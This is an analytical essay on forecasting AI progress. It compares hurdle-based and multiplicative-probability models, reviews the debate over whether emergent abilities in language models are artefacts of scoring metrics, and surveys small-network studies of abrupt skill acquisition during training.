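Davidson's model gives a different result because it counts percentage increases in effort as trials. If every 1% increase has the same chance of success, the number of trials grows with the logarithm of effort, which rises by the same amount each year when effort grows exponentially. The early probability of clearing n hard hurdles with known rates would therefore again rise as the n-th power of calendar time.

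The same hurdles and the same growth in effort can produce either an exponential or a power law. The result depends on whether 1,000 researcher-years in 2020 would advance the field as much as 1,000 in 1960, when they would have multiplied its total experience many times over. Davidson prefers to measure added effort as a percentage increase because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. That is a sensible way to express ignorance, but it doesn't establish how breakthroughs respond to additional work.

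### Multiplying ten probabilities

A list of requirements can produce a much lower forecast if the overall probability is not fixed in advance. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in large-scale use. They listed ten requirements that must be met by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

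Five of the ten are technical or industrial:

- suitable algorithms (60%)
- a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%)
- running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human (16%)
- cheap and capable robots (60%)
- a massive increase in the production of chips and electricity (46%)

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delays that AI causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by severe depressions (95%). All ten multiply to 0.4%.

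Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is almost certain to give a low probability. The ten would have to average about 79% for the product to reach even 10%. Their approach differs most from the conjunctive model in this respect, because Davidson sets the total first and makes each hurdle easier as the list grows. Their calculation is also for a single date, so it does not test whether progress starts slowly and then accelerates.

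Critics objected that many of the factors are correlated. If AI algorithms improve a lot, for instance, companies have more reason to build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their method allows for this, and formally they are right. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, whether or not the two are independent. They say their 46% estimate for chips and power would be much lower if it didn't assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that the same assumption led them to raise their estimates of the risks of war and regulation.

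Such numbers are hard to estimate well. The estimate for the risk of war is supposed to assume a world that already has working algorithms, cheap robots and a vastly larger chip industry. Critics noted that such a world would probably depend much less on factories in Taiwan, and dependence on those factories was a major part of the case for the 70%. The authors accepted that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

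Parallel paths are a more serious problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their requirements generic so that the list does not depend on any particular design, but some of the requirements can substitute for one another. Suppose the cost of running an AI must fall by a factor of 10,000. Hundredfold improvements in both algorithms and hardware would be enough, but so would a thousandfold improvement in one and a tenfold improvement in the other. If the two improvements are independent, and each is as likely to exceed a hundredfold by a given factor as to fall short by that factor, there is a 25% chance that both exceed a hundredfold but a 50% chance that their product is large enough. The paper combines software needs and hardware costs this way within its 16% estimate. Critics argued that the same trade-off applies to the rest of the list, since better AI could work with cruder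 robots or fewer chips.

The list also includes shocks that could delay AI but none that could speed it up. One critic added three: an international race, a sudden surge of investment, and key discoveries by an AI too expensive for general use. If each has a 5% chance of putting a delayed project back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors agreed that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers. The 14% is generous, though, because it lets any one of the three make up for every missing technical requirement. Still, the exchange shows that the 0.4% depends heavily on which events are on the list, not only on their probabilities.

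### What evolution implies about the difficulty of AI

We might look at how intelligence first arose instead of guessing how many breakthroughs AI needs. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers can probably do it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the objection that we might not be able to tell from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it had.

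Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist, which makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. This favours tails by a factor of 100, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

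The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since there would then be many more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will find this hard to accept. The self-sampling assumption gives that view no such support, so the details of Earth's history matter under it.

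One of those details is timing. As in the lock-picking example, hard steps that all succeed before a deadline fall at random points in the available time. Life on Earth had used about 80% of its available time when humans appeared. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing them all that early is 0.8⁷, or 21%. Shulman and Bostrom use this calculation to argue for fewer than eight hard steps. The limit is soft, because twelve steps would still have a 7% chance, but it does exclude hundreds of steps, since even 100 would have a chance of only about one in five billion.

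By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If the final step was recent and six earlier ones were scattered over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of the six also fell within those 6 million years is about 0.8%. So most of the hard steps, if there were any, probably happened long before our ancestors had anything like a human brain.

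This is encouraging for AI if engineers can skip the early steps. A computer runs on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal also does not seem to require extraordinary luck, because intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from our line.

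But none of these animals reached human-level intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom caution that their brains may work in ways that cannot be scaled up. All of them also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the later success of neurons in several lineages doesn't show whether neurons themselves evolved by luck.

An easy path for evolution also doesn't guarantee an easy one for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16, and another century of progress at the usual pace would not have closed the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computing power needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or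 25 orders of magnitude.

AI may therefore need more or fewer breakthroughs than evolution had hard steps, because whether a step is hard depends on the search method as well as the goal. Random mutation might take 100 billion years to find something that a team of engineers designs in a decade, and engineers may get stuck on problems that evolution never had to solve.

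## How can an ability appear suddenly when its parts improve smoothly?

Breakthroughs are hurdles for a whole field, but a single piece of work contains hurdles too. Suppose a task has L steps, an AI system gets each one right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the result. The system gets past the first step in a share q of its attempts. In a share q of those it also gets the second step right, so it is still on course after two steps in q × q of its attempts. Every further step multiplies the result by q again, which gives

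P(success) = q^L

For a task of 20 steps, the rule gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who graded the individual steps would see a fairly good system getting better, even if counting only finished tasks showed almost no success at 80% and a fast rise after 90%. Unlike the n-th-power rule, this formula does not involve time, so the shape of the curve over the years depends on how quickly q improves.

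To find the length of task that the system completes half the time, set q^L to one half and take logarithms:

L = ln 2 / (−ln q)

This length is 69 steps when q is 0.99 and 693 steps when q is 0.999. When errors are rare, −ln q nearly equals the error rate, 1 − q, so the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the length by about ten. If a system's error rate halved every year, the length would double every year, which is exponential growth without any new skill or threshold.

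When the steps differ in difficulty, their probabilities still multiply, and one unreliable step can largely determine the overall chance of success. Nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 50% give a 49% chance of success, and perfecting the nineteen would raise it by only one point.

The rule also assumes the steps are independent. Suppose a system gets 90% of steps right, but all its errors come from the tenth of its attempts in which it misunderstood the task. It would then complete a 20-step task 90% of the time, instead of the 12% expected if its errors were independent.

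### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

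Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for partly correct answers. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where the model picks one of a few options.

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule was the main explanation. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right is that number to the power L. The table shows an illustrative case in which the loss starts at 1 and halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

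| Parameters | One token right | Average errors in 5 tokens | All 5 right | All 20 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 1 billion | 61% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 78% | 1.1 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 100 billion | 88% | 0.6 | 54% | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 94% | 0.3 | 73% | 29% |

The average number of errors falls steadily, while the 20-token score stays near zero until the models are very large. But the last column is the 5-token column moved down two rows. Charts of emergence usually put model size on a logarithmic axis, where a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. The product rule alone therefore explains a long flat stretch better than it explains a jump within a single tenfold increase in size.

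Multiple-choice questions need another explanation, since they involve no chain of token probabilities to multiply. The usual score gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. Small test sets also make gains look more sudden, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

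Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was gradual. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the product rule predicts.

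"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next examines BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model benchmarks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any jumps in performance. In a hand-labelled list of jumps, more than 92% appeared under just two rules, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the results used those two rules. A more direct test changed the scoring rule for Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where they had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

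Researchers also produced a jump on purpose by changing how they scored small networks that classified handwritten characters. Networks of this kind improved steadily with size when scored on one image at a time, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to classify every image in a short series correctly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that emergence appears to exist only because of the choice of metric. The paper argues more cautiously that only some reported cases are artefacts, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also concedes that errors on different tokens are not independent.

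### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Several later papers found jumps that remained under continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points to four tasks with such jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the formula used to identify possible jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's cutoff, although most people would call the last increase a jump.

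*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The probability of the correct answer can change by any amount, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy cannot be the whole cause of the sudden improvement.

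*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reached a similar result for small models that learned addition. It scored each model by its loss on the worst token in the answer, a measure that also changes continuously. Models that differed only in their random starting point still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task with a provable minimum model size. The model has to follow a chain of references, and it cannot solve the task at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers. Changing how the task is scored cannot remove that requirement. At least one emergent ability is therefore not an artefact, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who never claimed that all of them are. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large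 Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

These results concern whether the underlying ability improves smoothly, which depends partly on changes inside the network. A separate objection is that even if the ability does improve smoothly, that may not help much.

### Whole tasks and early warning

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre bar. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the bar rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, and the second is more useful if clearing the bar is all that matters. The post argues that many real tasks are like this, especially long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong.

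A smooth measure would still give early warning if researchers could track it before the ability appears. They can do this for arithmetic by counting how many digits the model gets right. The post points out that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer may be able to predict the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

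*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later examined this problem in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It first measured the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to about 40% when the correct answer was compared only with the other options offered, and fell again when the result was converted to accuracy.

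A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 3%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.5% to 4%. The larger model now chooses the wrong answer where the smaller one chose correctly, even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled. Predicting a model's choice therefore requires forecasting the probability of every option. The Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. A score can thus make past progress look smooth without making future progress on a particular question predictable.

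Even a good forecast of step reliability may give a poor forecast for the task. If researchers expect q to be 95%, give or take three points, the chance of finishing 20 steps could be anything from 19% to 67%. The uncertainty grows with the length of the task, as does the effect of an improvement in q.

### Abilities that combine other abilities

So far the product rule has covered how a model carries out steps, but a related argument covers how it learns skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) named this argument multiplicative emergence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained image generators on simple pictures that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations. A small blue triangle differed from every training picture in at least two properties, so drawing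 one required the model to combine what it had learned.

The more a new combination differed from the training pictures, the later the models learned it. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the data. Around the 20th pass, the model could draw blue objects that differed from a training picture in one property, and around the 40th it suddenly could draw the small blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Adding the probabilities instead made progress look smooth.

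They explained the pattern with a simple model. Suppose an ability needs n skills, and the network has a fixed chance p of learning each missing skill at every training step. If it learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

While pt is small, this is close to (pt)^n, the n-th-power rule for hurdles that can come in any order. By the same formula, a long list of skills matters little once each one is fairly easy. If p is 1%, the network needs 69 steps for an even chance of learning one skill, about 270 for all ten skills on a list of ten, and about 495 for all hundred on a list of a hundred. The time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of skills, because the network is learning all of them at once.

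Each factor in this product is the chance that the network has learned a particular skill by a certain point in training, whereas q in q^L is the chance that a trained model uses a skill correctly on one occasion.

The experiment fits the simple model only loosely. The network learned shape and size early, but it learned colour late, probably because blue was rare in the training pictures, and it could not produce the small blue triangle until then. The slowest skill therefore largely determined the curve. The multiplication explains why early progress on shape and size did not show in the score, but not why the network learned colour when it did. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order with photographs of faces, and they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

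### Two tests from 2026

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether better single steps are enough to make longer tasks possible. They used reinforcement learning with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and invented four algebra-like puzzles so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one puzzle, three letters stand for the positions of three rotors. To combine two settings, the model adds the positions, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB.

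The models trained only on single operations, with 3,200 examples from each puzzle. The test had 800 tasks that required two to five operations in a row. Accuracy fell roughly as p^x, where p is the accuracy on one operation and x is the number of operations. Wang and colleagues also measured each operation separately, supplying the correct intermediate results, and multiplied the accuracies. The correlation between this product and success on the whole task ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the steps matter but weaker evidence that they are independent, because the product and actual success could rise together even if one were always well above the other.

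The main result concerned tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training on single operations, models solved 22.6% of these tasks at least one time in eight, with a mean success rate of 0.60 on that group. Reaching that rate on a five-step task would require about 90% accuracy per step. The mean leaves out tasks that improved but did not reach one success in eight. Most of the initially unsolved tasks stayed below that level, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical one.

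Some of the "unsolved" tasks may have been possible from the start but too unlikely to be solved in the sample, although Wang and colleagues describe the change as a genuinely new capability. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the task 0.24% of the time, and raising each step to 70% brings this to about 17%. A task with a 0.24% success rate would go unsolved in 128 attempts about 73% of the time. For a user who makes only a few attempts, the difference between an impossible task and such an unlikely one hardly matters.

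The training also made some single operations worse, especially in Llama and Gemma. A model can therefore become less likely to complete a chain that relies on one of those operations, even if its average score on the steps rises.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, February 2026) tracked abilities throughout training instead of comparing models before and after. Billa trained six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa saved up to 256 versions of each model during training and tested every version on 1,000 examples per task and level. The study counted an ability as acquired when a model's accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three versions in a row.

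During training, the average log-probability of the correct characters got halfway from its first value to its last 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that halfway point, accuracy was usually between 0 and 15%. Billa concluded that log-probability revealed earlier progress, but that reaching its halfway point did not mean the model had a usable ability.

A rough calculation shows why. The models chose among 41 possible characters. If a model starts by giving each an equal chance and ends almost certain of the right one, it is halfway there in log-probability when it gives the right character a probability of about 16%. Its chance of getting three characters in a row right is then only about 0.4%. Much of the early gain may come from learning simple things, such as that the answer to an addition problem is made up of digits.

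The midpoint would be a poor early warning because its position depends on the final log-probability, which nobody knows until training ends. Someone watching a model during training could see the log-probability rising, but not how much further it had to rise before the model could do the task.

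## Do models cross real thresholds during training?

A scoring rule can make smooth improvement look sudden, so a jump in a score doesn't show that anything inside the model changed abruptly. To look for such changes directly, researchers have mostly trained small networks on artificial tasks, where they know the skills involved and can measure each one separately.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

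In Michaud and colleagues' quantization account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most common skills first. It needs the k-th most common skill for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). Adding up the loss from the skills it still lacks gives the power-law loss curve.

Suppose each prediction depends on one skill, and lacking that skill always adds the same amount to the loss. A model with the K most common skills still pays for every rarer one. Its avoidable loss is then proportional to

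(K+1)^−(α+1) + (K+2)^−(α+1) + (K+3)^−(α+1) + …

For large K, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from K onwards, which is K^−α / α. The avoidable loss therefore falls as K^−α.

With α = 0.3, doubling K cuts the remaining loss by about 19% (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). If the model goes from 1,000 skills to 2,000, each new skill reduces the loss by only about 0.02%, so the total loss appears to fall smoothly even though the model gains each skill abruptly.

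The number of skills learned, K, also has to be linked to scale. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, K grows in proportion to network size, and the loss falls with size at the same exponent, α. If a model instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, rarer skills require more data. K then grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(α+1), and the loss falls as data to the power −α/(α+1). With α = 0.3, learning twice as many skills takes about 2.5 times as much data.

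The parity puzzles from the first section behaved this way, but the results for real language models are less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and measured a loss exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller sizes, though the seventh and largest did not fit the trend. Given that exponent, the theory predicts that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of about 1.08. To estimate those frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, give or take at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44 would also have agreed.

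A bigger difficulty is that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many skills, each helping a little. But they say the discreteness of skills is probably their "riskiest assumption", and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops they did find could also be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

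### Why a single skill follows an S-curve

The quantization account assumes that skills arrive abruptly but doesn't explain why. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, offer a mechanism for this abruptness in the parity puzzles. They trained a two-layer network on five versions of the puzzle, each involving three positions in a string of 32 ones and zeros, and compared it with a much simpler model whose equations they could solve.

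In the simple model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each layer. Training changes each number at a rate that depends on the size of the other. While both are close to zero, neither moves much. As one grows it speeds up the other, until the skill is nearly complete and there is little error left to correct. If x is the strength of the skill as a fraction of its full value, and x₀ is its starting value, then after training time T

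x = 1 / (1 + (1/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rT))

The rate r is proportional to how often the skill appears in the data. Suppose a skill starts at 0.01% of full strength and takes time T to reach 50%. It will be at only 1% by 0.5T and at 99% by 1.5T.

This produces a slow start and a steep rise without a series of hurdles or luck. The early growth is exponential, whereas a chain of hard steps would give a power law. The skill doesn't cross a threshold either, because it grows by the same percentage with every early update. It seems absent at first only because its starting value is tiny.

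Since r depends on frequency, the k-th skill arrives after a time proportional to k^(α+1). In the main experiment α was 0.6, so the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long as the first.

The simple model knows from the start which three positions matter, but a real network has to discover them. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by slowing the model's learning by a factor of 22, a constant they fitted to a network that learned a single puzzle. With the same constant, the equations predicted approximately when another network would learn each of the five puzzles. The equations made similar predictions for data and network size, using one fitted number for each. These numbers were the amounts a network needed to learn a puzzle, about 800 examples of it and about four hidden units. The times at which a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, learned the puzzles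 also grew as k^(α+1).

These predictions are less impressive because the five puzzles are equally hard and differ only in how often they appear. A constant fitted to one skill would be much less useful if the others were harder. The equations also assume that learning one skill has no effect on learning another. Even on these puzzles, the network took longer to finish learning each skill than the formula predicted, and small networks sometimes learned a rare puzzle instead of a common one.

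### When several abilities rest on one structure

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied a case in which several abilities depend on the same general knowledge. They invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Other rules determined which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and write sentences containing given words.

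The model learned the grammar within about 100 updates. At around 1,000 updates, it went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects, verbs and objects that could go together. Its scores on unscrambling and on using given words rose soon afterwards, and the loss dropped too, so the jumps did not depend on one scoring rule. The model learned which descriptions suit which nouns last. Its progress on this was gradual but began at a visible bend in the curve, at roughly 10,000 updates.

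Lubana and colleagues explain this last stage with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a large network. Each noun and each property is a dot, and a line connects any two that have appeared together in training. If the model has seen a man walk, a lawyer walk and a man described as stoic, a path leads from "lawyer" to "stoic", although the model has never seen that combination. When there are few lines, the dots form only small connected groups. Once the number of lines passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs, a large share of the dots join into one group. One class in this language has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, so the change comes at about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs.

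This is a real threshold because most untaught combinations are out of reach before it, and many become inferable just beyond it. The large cluster still starts from nothing and grows as more lines are added.

According to the theory, quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed to reach the bend. The results for descriptions fit this prediction fairly well. For unscrambling, though, the training needed to reach takeoff grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties required eight times the training. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for that exponent. The theory explains when the general structure forms, but not yet how much longer it takes for an ability that uses the structure to appear.

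### Stages that come in the same order

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a task for small transformers in which each sequence lists facts such as "ab = c". The letters stand for members of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. What each letter stands for changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work out each answer from the facts in that sequence.

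Different training runs went through the same stages. The models first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group. Next, the loss fell sharply as they learned to copy the answer from an identical fact earlier in the sequence, and then from the same fact with its two letters swapped. They then gradually got better at both recognizing the identity element, which leaves other members unchanged, as zero does in addition, and ruling out impossible answers. Last, they learned to chain facts together, but reached only about 60% accuracy on questions that needed this.

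In the model that Todd and colleagues analyzed, a single attention head, a component that transformers use to fetch information from earlier in the text, did nearly all the copying. The skill of using the identity element has two parts. One raises the probability of both letters in the question, which is enough to get about half of these questions right. The other, which develops later, lowers the probability of the identity element. The first part therefore improved accuracy before the second had developed, whereas a chain of hurdles brings no gain until the last one is cleared.

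Todd and colleagues think the later skills build on copying, but a model that simply learned the most often useful skills first would learn them in much the same order. Averaged over sequences of different lengths, copying an identical fact answers about 68% of the training questions, and copying a swapped one answers another 12%. The identity element, elimination and chaining add only 3 to 4% each. These shares depend partly on the order of counting, since each method got credit only for questions that the earlier ones had left. One could test the two explanations by making copying rarer in the training data and seeing whether the model learns the skills in a different order.

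### Emergence as nucleation

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, applies the idea of nucleation to circuits, which are groups of components that carry out one computation together. In nucleation, a crystal begins to grow in a liquid when enough molecules happen to line up at once, while smaller clusters form and dissolve. Dong argues that the last parts of a circuit must also line up at the same moment, because having all but one of them gives almost no benefit. If each missing part has its own small chance of being in place, those chances multiply, and the rate at which circuits form is proportional to e^(−βK), where K is the number of missing parts and β reflects how much each one slows formation.

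The main test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after reading "A B" and later "A" again. Induction depends on one attention head that looks at the previous token and another that uses this information to find what followed the current token last time. The previous-token head develops first, so Dong used it as a precursor. In five Pythia models, induction took 1.241 times as many training updates to appear as the precursor did. Dong fixed that ratio, specified in advance that predictions should fall within 25% of the true time, and applied it to six other models. All six predictions fell within that range, with a median error of 5%. Other reasonable definitions of when an ability appears gave median errors of 4.4% to 13%. In OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, the ratio was 1.244.

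Five of the six test models were Pythia models trained on a version of the same data with duplicates removed, so they were closely related to the five used to measure the ratio. The sixth was larger than any of those. The test also provides little evidence about nucleation itself, because a ratio measured on five similar models could predict the timing in six more regardless of the mechanism, as long as the precursor is reliable. The warning is also short: if the precursor appears at update 1,000, induction is expected at about update 1,240.

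Dong presents the result as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the timing of emergence depends on a network's random starting point. Both could be right, because a slow start might delay the precursor and induction by the same factor and leave the ratio of their timings unchanged.

Other experiments test the mechanism more directly. When small networks were missing three parts of a task, they took similar times to learn it whether the task had three, four or five parts in total (medians of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 updates). In Pythia, Dong disabled one part of a circuit in 32 cases covering seven abilities. A median of 17% of the ability survived. If the loss had been proportional to the missing part, 50 to 83% would have survived.

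Dong also trained small networks 60 times in each of several settings. In the hardest settings, after an initial delay, the waiting times looked like those for a single event with a constant hazard rate. A chain of several comparable hurdles would have made them cluster more tightly around the average. If a network keeps each part once it has it, the chance of having all n parts rises at first as the n-th power of time, which produces the slow start. If all the parts must line up at once, the chance of success is the same at every attempt. The share of successful networks then rises in a straight line from the end of the delay, however many parts there are, though more parts make the line less steep.

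The evidence for this is incomplete. Dong later found that the networks in those hardest settings had used a two-part shortcut to solve a task meant to need three parts. Direct measurements covered only two to four parts, a range in which an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit about equally well.

The sharpest threshold in the preprint is in the share of training data made up of passages with repeated text, rather than in the length of training. In a 70-million-parameter model, induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where that share was 26% or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, using eight times as many tokens per update made no difference. These runs had a fixed length, and Dong expects that in much longer runs induction would sometimes form below the threshold and then disappear.

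Dong tested only Pythia and OLMo models, none larger than 1.4 billion parameters. The advance predictions covered only induction, not a general set of benchmarks. Several of the experiments that changed the data had only two or three runs per condition.

### From small networks to large models

These studies show that abrupt internal changes can happen, but they are much weaker evidence about how much of a large model's progress consists of such changes. A network trained on five separate puzzles will almost inevitably learn separate skills, and the researchers built the power law into the parity data. The skills needed for natural text overlap, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that they might be better pictured as a hierarchy in which some depend on others. They also note that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, whereas in their own account a larger network only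 has room for more skills.

Model size may also make thresholds harder to see. In small or early Pythia models, Dong could eliminate copying by disabling one of two heads. By the end of training in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, disabling any single head had little effect because other heads did the same job. An ability with this kind of redundancy may appear or disappear less abruptly than one that depends on a single circuit.

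None of these experiments included reinforcement learning either. At that stage of training, developers choose the tasks, so they decide how often a model practises a given skill. How often the skill appears in ordinary text would then poorly predict what the model learns next.

### What the exponents measure

If researchers found a way around one of six hard steps, the chance of success would rise as the fifth power of time instead of the sixth. In the quantization account, removing one skill or doubling the number of skills at every level of rarity leaves the exponent of the loss curve unchanged, because the exponent depends only on how quickly skills become rarer down the ranking.

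The exponent may reflect how much skills vary in difficulty rather than frequencies. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) models learning as a series of escapes over barriers and derives power-law waiting times from the spread of barrier heights. If each extra unit of height makes a skill take ten times as long to learn, and half as many skills have barriers at least that high, then the share of skills still missing halves every time training becomes ten times longer. This is a power law with an exponent of about −0.3, which again is not a count of hurdles.

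Progress in the quantization account also slows with training, whereas models of sequential hurdles predict a steep rise. With α = 0.3, the number of skills learned grows as training time to the power 0.77, so each new skill takes longer than the last. Ten times as much training cuts the remaining loss by about 41%. In a model with six hard steps, ten times as much time multiplies a small chance of success by a million.

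If frequency alone decides when a model learns each skill, a task that needs several skills still does not produce the n-th power. Suppose a task requires the 10th, 50th and 200th most common skills. With the same α, the model learns them after about 20, 160 and 980 times as much training as the first skill took, and it can do the task once it has learned the last of them. Requiring the 100th skill as well would not delay this.

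## Does an AI agent's work on a long task behave like a chain of independent steps?

To apply the product rule, we must know how many steps a task contains, and for most real tasks nobody does. For METR's tasks, the time they take humans can stand in for the number of steps. Suppose every minute of a task carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake, whatever happened in the minutes before. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would then complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, because a four-hour task amounts to four one-hour tasks in a row.

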